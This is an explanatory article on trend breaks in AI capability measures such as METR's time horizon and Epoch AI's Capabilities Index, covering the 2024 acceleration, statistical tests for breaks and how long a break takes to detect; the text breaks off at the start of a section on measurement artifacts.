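# Trend breaks in AI capability growth and what they do to forecasts

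## What is a trend break, and which AI trends can break?

Forecasters often predict the year in which AI systems will be able to do some stated thing. A common method is trend extrapolation, in which a forecaster plots past models' scores on some measure of capability against the models' release dates, fits a line and extends it. The forecast is the date when the line crosses a chosen threshold. A trend break is a lasting change in how the measure grows, after which the old line gives the wrong date.

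Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, made a forecast of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They measured the length of task that a model can complete half the time, defining length as the time a skilled person would need. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 39 minutes. Their threshold was one working month, or 167 hours, which is about eight doublings above 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, eight doublings take 4.8 years, so they forecast that models would reach the threshold in late 2029.

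The calculation assumes that the 218-day figure holds for the whole 4.8 years. A growth rate has causes, such as larger computers, better training methods and more money. A regime is a period in which the same causes drive progress and the trend keeps one slope. Extending the line assumes that the present regime lasts until the threshold. Kwa and colleagues say that their error bars leave out future changes in the growth rate, which they count among their largest uncertainties. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that their own extrapolation doesn't account for what drives the trend. They note that the trend could bend if growth in computing power slows or if AI systems speed up AI research.

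### Three shapes that look alike

A slope change is a lasting change in the measure's growth rate. A level jump is a one-time rise, after which the measure grows at its old rate from a higher level. With smooth curvature, the growth rate changes gradually all the time, so no single date marks a break.

The three are hard to tell apart with few data points. Suppose an index starts at 100 and someone measures it every six months. In the first column below, it gains 5 points per half-year until year 2 and 8 points per half-year after that. In the second, it gains 5 points per half-year throughout, plus a one-time gain of 6 points just after year 2. In the third, it gains 3.5 points in the first half-year, and each later gain is one point larger than the last.

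| Year | Slope change | Level jump | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 105 | 103.5 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 108 |
| 1.5 | 115 | 115 | 113.5 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2.5 | 128 | 131 | 127.5 |
| 3 | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| 3.5 | 144 | 141 | 145.5 |
| 5.5 | 176 | 161 | 193.5 |

Up to year 3.5 the columns never differ by more than 4.5 points, and at year 3 they agree exactly. If each measurement has an error of about 4.5 points, an observer at year 3.5 cannot tell which column is correct. But the smooth curve reaches 180 points at year 5, the slope change at about year 5.8, and the level jump at about year 7.4, while the old line without any break would have reached it at year 8. The detection lag is the time between a break and the point at which the data can show it, and in this example it has not yet ended at year 3.5.

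The same problem arises with real scores. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares eight candidate curves. One is a single straight line. Another consists of separate lines for two kinds of model, so the level can jump and the slope can change at the same time. A third is a line that may bend at one date if the bend improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. The other five are smooth, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which rises to infinity at the date t₀.

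There is an argument for taking upward curvature seriously even where the data look straight. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task a human expert can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If developers ever build such a system, the trend must eventually grow faster than any exponential. The trend could also curve downward. A logistic curve rises steeply and then levels off, and its early part looks exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data because, with only the left side of the curve to go on, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

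### Which bends count

A chart of AI scores can bend even when the underlying trend in AI progress has not changed. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, usually scored from 0 to 100%. Scores rise slowly at first, while nearly every problem is too hard, then faster, and must flatten as models near full marks. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate this way within years or even months of their introduction. A slowdown near the top of one benchmark is therefore no evidence that AI progress has slowed. To study trend breaks, researchers need a measure that has no ceiling and covers many years of models, and most of the debate relies on two such measures.

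### The 50% time horizon

METR's measure is based on how long tasks take people. For the first version, Kwa and colleagues assembled about 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips. The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, on most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks without a successful timed attempt, the researchers estimated the length.

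The AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and the attempts count as passes or failures. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, fitted separately for each model:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and METR fits h and β to the model's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls off with task length. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time as h · (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15, a ratio of about four, which implies a β of about 1. With that β, the curve predicts 80% success on tasks a quarter as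 long as the 50% horizon and 20% on tasks four times as long.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in units of human labour. It is not, as the name might suggest, how long an AI can work on its own, as one of the main authors stressed in a January post for METR (2026). AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. The chance of success is also not 50% on every task of that length. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times correspond to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and an employee who knows the code might need far less time.

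METR plots the horizons of frontier models, those with the best results so far, against release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale represent equal multiplications, so a straight line means the horizon grows by the same factor every month. This is exponential growth, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. On this plot, the slope change from the invented example is a change in doubling time, and the level jump multiplies all later horizons by a fixed factor without changing the doubling time.

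The slope of the trend is also more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. If METR happens to have picked tasks that are easy for AI given how long they take humans, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope won't change much. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope for this reason. The slope is less trustworthy at the longest horizons, where the newest models are and where any recent break would appear. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 were eight hours or longer, and people had completed only 5 of those under timed conditions. By May, METR was marking every horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of evaluations in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to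 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks, 41 in the version described in Epoch AI's overview. No model has been scored on all of them, so the index links benchmarks through models that were scored on more than one. In the data Epoch AI publishes with the index, for example, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition math problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder math benchmark. GPT-4 links GSM8K to OTIS Mock AIME, and GPT-5 links OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath, so a model scored only on GSM8K can be placed on the same scale as one scored only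 on FrontierMath.

The statistical model behind the index resembles item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Ho and colleagues use this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. If the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The benchmark's discrimination, α_b, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. In classical item response theory, the left side of the equation would be the probability of a correct answer to one question. Ho and colleagues use the average score on a whole benchmark instead, because results for single questions are often unavailable. They searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit does not use the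 models' release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every C and D, or if you divide every C and D by some factor and multiply every α by it. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, which is larger for benchmarks with high discrimination.

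A straight line in the ECI therefore lacks the natural interpretation that a straight line in log horizons has. It means that the frontier gains the same number of points each year, but the points don't correspond to hours or any other quantity that could be said to double. Epoch AI states in its FAQ that absolute slopes on the index are meaningless but relative changes in slope are meaningful. Changing the unit multiplies the slopes before and after a break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio does depend on the logistic form of the curve, however, because a different S-shaped curve could stretch one part of the scale relative to another and bend a straight line.

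METR's time horizon can give ECI scores a more concrete meaning. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. This relationship was observed in the data, and neither measure is built in a way that guarantees it will last. A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied and worse on one that involves images, so progress in a year when developers concentrate on coding may look faster or slower depending on the mix of tests.

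### How developers make and run the models

The systems on these charts are large language models, which are networks with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that read text and write it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of their training. As the network processes a vast body of text, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next more probable. A network that gets good at this also learns grammar, facts and some ability to solve problems. For years, developers improved models mainly through more pretraining, with larger networks, more text and more compute (the total amount of calculation). Kwa and colleagues estimate that training compute grew by a factor of at least 10,000 from GPT-2 to the leading models of early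 2025. The returns to pretraining are the gains in capability from a further increase of this kind.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts a problem many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can thus learn from its own successes instead of only imitating text that people wrote. RL works best where a computer can check the result, such as a numerical answer or code that must pass tests. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Tasks that can be checked automatically are also convenient for benchmarks, so the skills that RL improves most easily are heavily represented in the measures of progress.

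A reasoning model is one trained, largely by RL, to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it answers. It may break the problem into parts, try an approach, and start again after finding a mistake. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first well-known example. Earlier models could also write out intermediate steps when a user asked for them, but their training had not rewarded long chains that end in a correct answer. The boundary is not sharp, and Epoch AI points out that more RL, written reasoning and more computation at answer time all arrived within a few months, so it is hard to attribute a change in the trend to any one of them.

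Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Every token requires some, so a model uses more when it reasons at length or makes many attempts and keeps the best one. This can raise scores substantially. In the data that Epoch AI publishes with the ECI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22% of the OTIS Mock AIME problems without extended reasoning, 47% with 16,000 tokens for reasoning, 53% with 32,000 and 58% with 64,000. The model was the same in all four cases, but its ECI went from 136.2 to 139.2. The frontier on a chart can therefore rise because developers have trained a better model or because a model has used more computation per answer.

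## How much faster did measured progress become in 2024?

Published estimates of the 2024 acceleration range from a 40% rise in the growth rate to slightly more than a doubling. All of them come from METR or Epoch AI and draw on overlapping sets of models. They differ mainly because the analysts started their data in different years and placed the break at different dates. The time-horizon estimates also differ because they use two versions of METR's tasks.

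### METR's doubling times

Kwa and colleagues published the first estimate in March 2025. They found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249). The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. They obtained the interval by randomly resampling the tasks and the models' attempts 10,000 times and refitting the trend each time. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not for a change in slope, because each fit is a single straight line.

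Growth in the same data may have sped up towards the end. Among the 2024 models alone, the horizon doubled every 104 days, and o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run line. Kwa and colleagues put much less trust in the recent rate, because only six of their models dated from 2024 or early 2025 and the gap was hard to distinguish from noise. Their estimates also depended on the starting year. At an earlier stage of the work, when their series began in 2023, the horizon doubled about every six months across all the models but about every three months across the 2024 models alone. To extend the series back to 2019, they wrote 66 tasks that take a person less than a minute, which were easy enough to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

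"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems from open-source projects, and found a doubling time of about 70 days. The researchers distrusted this figure because the annotators had underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which makes the horizons of weak models too short and the growth too steep.

Later models supported the faster rate. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote in a post for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication. Sixfold growth is 2.6 doublings, so the doubling time was about 106 days, close to the earlier estimate of 104 days, which was based on very few models.

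METR published new doubling times later that month, when it moved to its enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. On the new suite, the doubling time is 196.5 days for the full series since 2019, 130.8 days (interval 107 to 161) for models since 2023, and 88.6 days for models since 2024. On the old suite, the figures for the same periods are 195.8 days (162 to 223), 165.3 days (129 to 211) and 108.9 days. The figures for the period since 2024 have no intervals.

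Switching to the new task suite barely changed the doubling time for the full series, partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old horizons. The doubling time since 2023 fell to 130.8 days, which raised the measured growth rate by about a quarter, because older models did worse on the new suite and newer ones did better. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and that of the November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time lies inside the old interval, but this is weak reassurance because the interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give, and 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, some in revised form.

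METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a further revision, made on 3 March to correct a mistake in the curve fitting. The procedure had penalized large values of the steepness parameter β, which made every curve slightly too flat. This tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. When the penalty was removed, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. The mistake had therefore exaggerated growth slightly. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and more than six doublings separate GPT-4 from Claude Opus 4.5 on the new suite.

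Poleg's web page *The Task Horizon*, which charts METR's results, puts the fitted doubling time after the correction at about 188 days for the full series and about 129 days since 2023. By then the results covered 26 models, the latest from April 2026. The correction alone would have lengthened the doubling time, so the newer models presumably offset that effect.

### Epoch AI's two pairs of slopes

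Epoch AI published its estimate for the ECI in December 2025. It first extended the index back to December 2021 by including older models with as few as three benchmark scores. Of the 149 models in the data, 17 had set a new high when they came out. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight segments to those 17 points. It tried 5,000 dates for the break between the segments and kept the one that gave the smallest sum of squared errors.

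The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the models with replacement and refitting the line. The resulting 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate, 13 to 18 for the later rate and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio. The interval for the break date spans 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024.

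A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for the frontier since September 2024, when o1-preview and o1-mini came out. Before rounding, the rates are about 6.4 and 14.2, a ratio of 2.2. This time Epoch AI divided the models by kind instead of by date and fitted a separate line to each group. The non-reasoning line runs through 10 models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, each the best non-reasoning model when it came out. The reasoning line runs through 13 models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

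The earlier rate is lower in this analysis mostly because it leaves out the period before GPT-4. In the December data, the frontier rose 17 points in 15 months, from 109 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023. It gained less than 2 points over the next 13 months, reaching 127 with GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The rate of 8.3 points a year averages the fast period and the nearly flat one, while an analysis that begins with GPT-4 includes only the nearly flat one. The scores for the fast period are also uncertain. Epoch AI advises caution with all ECI estimates from before 2023, and the interval for GLaM runs from 89 to 116. Epoch AI reports that excluding these models does not substantially change its conclusions.

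A line through the flat year alone would rise much more slowly than 6 points a year. The non-reasoning line is steeper because it continues to February 2025, and non-reasoning models gained 10 points in the eleven months after GPT-4 Turbo. The December analysis includes those months in the fast period, which helps explain why the break it finds falls five months before the first reasoning model.

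The later rates differ less, at 15.5 points a year in the December fit and 14.2 for the reasoning line. The reasoning and non-reasoning lines are fitted separately, so they don't have to meet. In mid-September 2024 the reasoning line is at 137.3 points and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a gap equal to almost nine months of progress at the slower non-reasoning rate. The two halves of the December fit must meet, so a jump like this can only appear there as a steeper slope, which may account for part of the extra point a year. The next section uses statistical tests to examine whether there was a jump at all.

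### Why Epoch AI finds a smaller acceleration in METR's data

Epoch AI also looked for a break in METR's time horizons and found that growth became 40% faster in October 2024. METR's figures suggest a larger change. Dividing the doubling time for the full series by the doubling time since 2024 gives a speedup of 1.8 times on the old suite and 2.2 times on the new one. Epoch AI used the old suite, a month before Time Horizon 1.1 introduced the new one, so the difference to explain is between Epoch AI's 1.4 and METR's 1.8.

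Much of the measured speedup comes from the starting date, because the flat year in the ECI also appears in the time horizons. In the old-suite data that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and its November 2023 version had one of 8.6 minutes. At the long-run rate, the horizon should have grown from 5.4 minutes to about 19 by the end of February 2024, but Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of only 6.4 minutes at that point.

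Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of 289 minutes in November 2025. The average doubling time up to that point is 171 days counting from GPT-4 and 115 days counting from Claude 3 Opus. Those two earlier models had almost equal horizons, but Claude 3 Opus came out nearly a year later, so about the same growth took less time. These averages use only the end points but are close to METR's fitted values of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. A series that begins in 2024 includes the recovery from the stall but not the stall itself.

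Epoch AI's earlier period runs from GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds, to October 2024. It includes the stall and the faster growth on either side, including the months when Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview raised the horizon to around 20 minutes. Calculated from the end points, the doubling time averaged about 195 days from GPT-2 to o1-preview. After o1-preview, the doubling time depends heavily on which model ends the series. It is 118 days with Claude Opus 4.5 and 151 days with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days earlier and had a horizon of 162 minutes. Those rates are 1.6 and 1.3 times as fast as before, and Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 lies between them.

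Moving the break from January to October 2024 shifts the first part of the recovery into the earlier period, which raises that period's growth rate and leaves only about 14 months of data after the break. A forecaster who adopts the 89-day doubling time as the new normal assumes that none of the growth in 2024 was catching up after the stall. If some of it was, the lasting rate is slower, and the 129-day doubling time measured since 2023 is a more cautious choice because that period includes the stall.

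### The estimates side by side

The ratio in the table is the later growth rate divided by the earlier one. For doubling times, this means dividing the earlier figure by the later one, since a shorter doubling time means faster growth. Where the break date is marked "chosen", the analyst set it in advance instead of searching for the date that fit best.

| Measure and source | Break date | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
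|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, Kwa and colleagues | Start of 2024 (chosen) | 212 days, whole series | 104 days, 2024 models only | 2.0 |
| 50% time horizon, old suite, METR | Start of 2024 (chosen) | 195.8 days, whole series | 108.9 days | 1.8 |
| 50% time horizon, new suite, METR | Start of 2024 (chosen) | 196.5 days, whole series | 88.6 days | 2.2 |
| 50% time horizon, new suite, models since 2023, METR | Start of 2024 (chosen) | 130.8 days, all models since 2023 | 88.6 days | 1.5 |
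| 50% time horizon, old suite, Epoch AI | October 2024 (fitted) | About 195 days, from end points | 118 to 151 days, from end points | 1.4 |
| ECI, split by date, Epoch AI | 8 April 2024 (fitted) | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 (1.3 to 3.1) |
| ECI, split by kind of model, Epoch AI | September 2024 (chosen) | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.2 |

The "before" figures from METR and from Kwa and colleagues also cover the fast period, so they are not strictly rates before the break. This makes little difference for the full series. On the old suite, the doubling time calculated from the end points, GPT-2 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4, is 189 days, close to the 195.8 days for the whole series. It matters more for the models since 2023, because most of those data come from after the break, so the true ratio for that row is probably higher than 1.5.

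Every ratio in the table lies within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. All the estimates show faster growth, and they are consistent with the rate roughly doubling. But an increase of only 40% fits almost as well if the new rate is compared with the average since GPT-2.

### The frontier since then

On the ECI, the faster rate has held for almost two years. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro 155.1 in December, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 162.5 in June. The line that Epoch AI fitted to the frontier was at 162.0 when Claude Fable 5 was released and had risen to about 165 by 1 September, when Epoch AI took its data. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5's score by then, though Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.5 points of it in July. The frontier went longer without a new high between o1 in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025,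 so a pause of this length is not evidence of a slowdown. These data also show no further acceleration, although Anthropic reports one on its own version of the index.

The time horizon is harder to track. METR estimated it at 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Confidence intervals for such models often run from half the estimate to twice it. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference is about three quarters of a doubling, or two months of growth at the 89-day rate, and comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. When METR asked, Anthropic said the model had not trained on any of the public tasks.

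The shape of the fitted curve adds to the uncertainty. When METR replaced the model's occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had made the logistic curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Errors in the task lengths probably also inflate the highest horizon estimates. METR's rough adjustment for these errors lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40% with the current type of curve, but METR stresses that the size of this effect is very uncertain.

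METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The 16-hour limit on reliable measurements dates from May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker. At a doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon of new models would grow from 12 hours to above that limit in little more than a month. Time Horizon 1.1 therefore cannot show whether the growth rate changed after early 2026.

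## Could the 2024 break be noise or an effect of measurement?

A line fitted to a few scattered points will nearly always fit a little better if it is allowed to bend. There are few frontier models and their scores are uncertain, so the 2024 break could be chance. It could also come from the tests, which changed over the same years as the models.

### How analysts test for a break

Segmented regression fits a line that may change slope at a date τ:

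y = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the index score or the logarithm of the time horizon, and t is the release date. The slope is b before τ and b + c after it, so the slope changes if c is not zero. The two segments meet at τ. An analyst can also allow for a jump in level by fitting two separate lines that need not meet.

The Chow test, a standard tool in econometrics, compares two separate lines with a single line through all the points. Let S₁ be the sum of squared errors around the single line and S₂ the sum around the two lines together. With n points,

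F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

The numerator of F is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator measures the remaining scatter. If a single straight line plus independent noise produced the data, F is usually near 1.

In Epoch AI's ECI data from September 2026, for example, 18 models set a new high from GPT-4 onwards, five of them before o1-mini. Fitting a single line leaves a squared error of 167, while fitting two lines divided at o1-mini's release in September 2024 leaves 19, which gives an F-statistic of about 53. With 18 points and a break date fixed in advance, F would exceed 3.7 by chance only one time in twenty.

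However, nobody fixed the date in advance. Trying every date and keeping the highest F makes a large value more likely to occur by chance, so the test needs a stricter threshold. In large samples, the 5% threshold rises from about 3.0 for a known date to about 5.9 for a search over the middle 70% of the data. In this example the search also picks September 2024, and its F of 53 is far above either threshold. That value still exaggerates the evidence, because the test assumes independent errors and the models' scores depend on shared benchmarks.

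The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) handles the cost of flexibility differently. It equals n · ln(S/n) + p · ln(n), where S is the squared error and p the number of parameters, and lower is better. With 18 points, each extra parameter must earn back 2.9 units. Counting the break date as a parameter pays at least part of the price of the search. On the same 18 models, the criterion gives:

| Curve | Parameters | Squared error | BIC |
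|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 167 | 46 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 89 | 38 |
| Two lines that meet | 4 | 31 | 21 |
| Two lines that may jump | 5 | 19 | 16 |

Both kinds of break beat the straight line and the quadratic by a wide margin. The separate lines also beat the connected ones, which is some evidence for a jump in September 2024 as well as a change of slope. This may be why the connected fit in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the bend as early as April 2024.

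The evidence for the slope change depends heavily on GPT-4. Without it, F drops from 53 to about 7, and the slope before September 2024 rises from 2 points a year to more than 11, not far below the 14 that followed. The break that remains is mostly the jump. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version scored only 121.9. If the March version had scored the same, the early slope would be about 6 points a year. That is still less than half the later rate, and no other 2023 model in the data came close to the frontier of early 2024. The flat year looks real, but how flat it was depends largely on GPT-4's uncertain score.

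### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Analysts can also judge a curve by how well it predicts. In expanding-window cross-validation, they fit the curve to the data up to some date, measure its errors on later AI models, add one more model to the fitted data and repeat. A bend that only fits noise doesn't reduce these errors, because the noise doesn't continue into the later data.

Epoch AI used this method in its April 2026 report on whether capabilities had accelerated. It examined four metrics:

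- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the newer task suite
- a math index, built from models' answers to individual questions in several benchmarks and competitions
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

The eight candidates were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves, including a quadratic and an exponential. Because the time horizon was already on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

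Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, since the choice of models can create a bend. The first version kept only models that set a new high. The second kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best score available on each day, and the fourth did the same but drew straight lines between successive highs. This keeps a period with many releases from looking like fast progress just because it contributes more points. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

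The first fitting windows ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the math index and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI measured prediction errors over several distances but had chosen beforehand to use six months as its main test. To check how firm the ranking was, it removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the group of best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal significance test.

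Across the ECI, the time horizon and the math index, the separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several of the upward-bending smooth curves did nearly as well on each metric alone, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best.

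This is good evidence against constant growth on the first three metrics, but much weaker evidence that the break was sharp rather than gradual. The three results also overlap, because the math index and the ECI share several benchmarks. Cross-validation doesn't remove all the benefit of hindsight, because Epoch AI drew up its list of curves in 2026, when the importance of reasoning models was well known. But a forecaster in late 2024 could have identified the reasoning models, so separating them from other models doesn't require hindsight.

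WeirdML V2 is hard to interpret. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on these conditions. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real break might not show up in it.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian version of item response theory and reaches a more sceptical result. Linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating trends in the logarithm of the horizon all fit the existing data equally well. This result and Epoch AI's can both be right, because none of the four trends includes a break, and the paper compares fit to past data whereas Epoch AI tested predictions. The choice of curve greatly affects longer-range forecasts. The 95% interval for the date when the horizon reaches 125 years is June 2031 to October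 2033 on the linear trend and July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic.

### Tests with planted accelerations

Nobody knows for certain whether a break occurred in real data, so Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which they did know. In a typical set, 600 simulated models appeared over ten years, and each took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The models' true capability rose linearly, with random noise, until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast. They then discarded the true capability values and kept only the benchmark scores.

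They then estimated capability from those scores, as they do for real models, and fitted two connected line segments to the frontier, estimating both the break date and the slopes. They counted a result as an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a set threshold.

The procedure detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model accelerated. Larger accelerations did not shorten the delay by much. Noise had a far greater effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

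This speed comes with many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues planted no acceleration, the procedure still flagged one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the procedure never missed it, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

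On the real scores, the procedure found a break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 capability units a year before it and 0.689 after it. The ratio is 1.95, just below the twofold threshold, so the break did not count as an acceleration under the procedure's own rule. That small shortfall matters little. The false-alarm rate is a more serious problem, and the artificial data were in some ways easier than the real data. The simulated noise was independent from one model to the next, and growth before the break was perfectly steady, with no stall like the one in 2023.

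### How long a break stays hidden

The two to three months in the simulations assume dozens of models a year. METR's series has far fewer, and its estimates are less precise. Suppose that the doubling time of the 50% horizon falls from seven months to four. After m months, the horizon has doubled m/4 times instead of m/7, which puts the new line above the old one by these amounts:

| Months after the break | Gap in doublings | Gap as a factor |
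|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 1.29 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 1.93 | 3.8 |

METR's interval for GPT-5 on the new suite runs from 117 to 480 minutes, a factor of 4.1, or about two doublings. Six months after the break, the gap between the old and new trend lines is less than a third of that width, so a single model exactly on the new line would also be consistent with the old one.

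The gap between the old and new trend lines takes just over nine months to reach a factor of two, the usual size of METR's error in each direction. Measuring several models makes the break detectable somewhat sooner. If METR measures a new frontier model every two months, each with an independent standard error of half a doubling, and the old line is known exactly, the new slope is two standard errors from the old one after about seven months. The errors are not independent, though, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. METR points out that this makes comparisons between models more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest.

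*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* similarly argues that the published chart shows the trend over several years, but that over shorter periods its confidence intervals are too wide to separate models whose abilities clearly differ.

A break can show up sooner in the ECI, especially if it includes a jump. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7), while the line for non-reasoning models was at about 134. In principle, three months of reasoning models were enough to show that the frontier had left the old line, though not to measure its new slope. But people also need time to build the measure and analyse it, and Epoch AI did not publish its estimate of the break until December 2025.

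### Did the tests change instead of the models?

More data can reduce noise, but not a distortion in the measure itself. A distortion could produce an apparent break in 2024 only if it affected later models differently from earlier ones.

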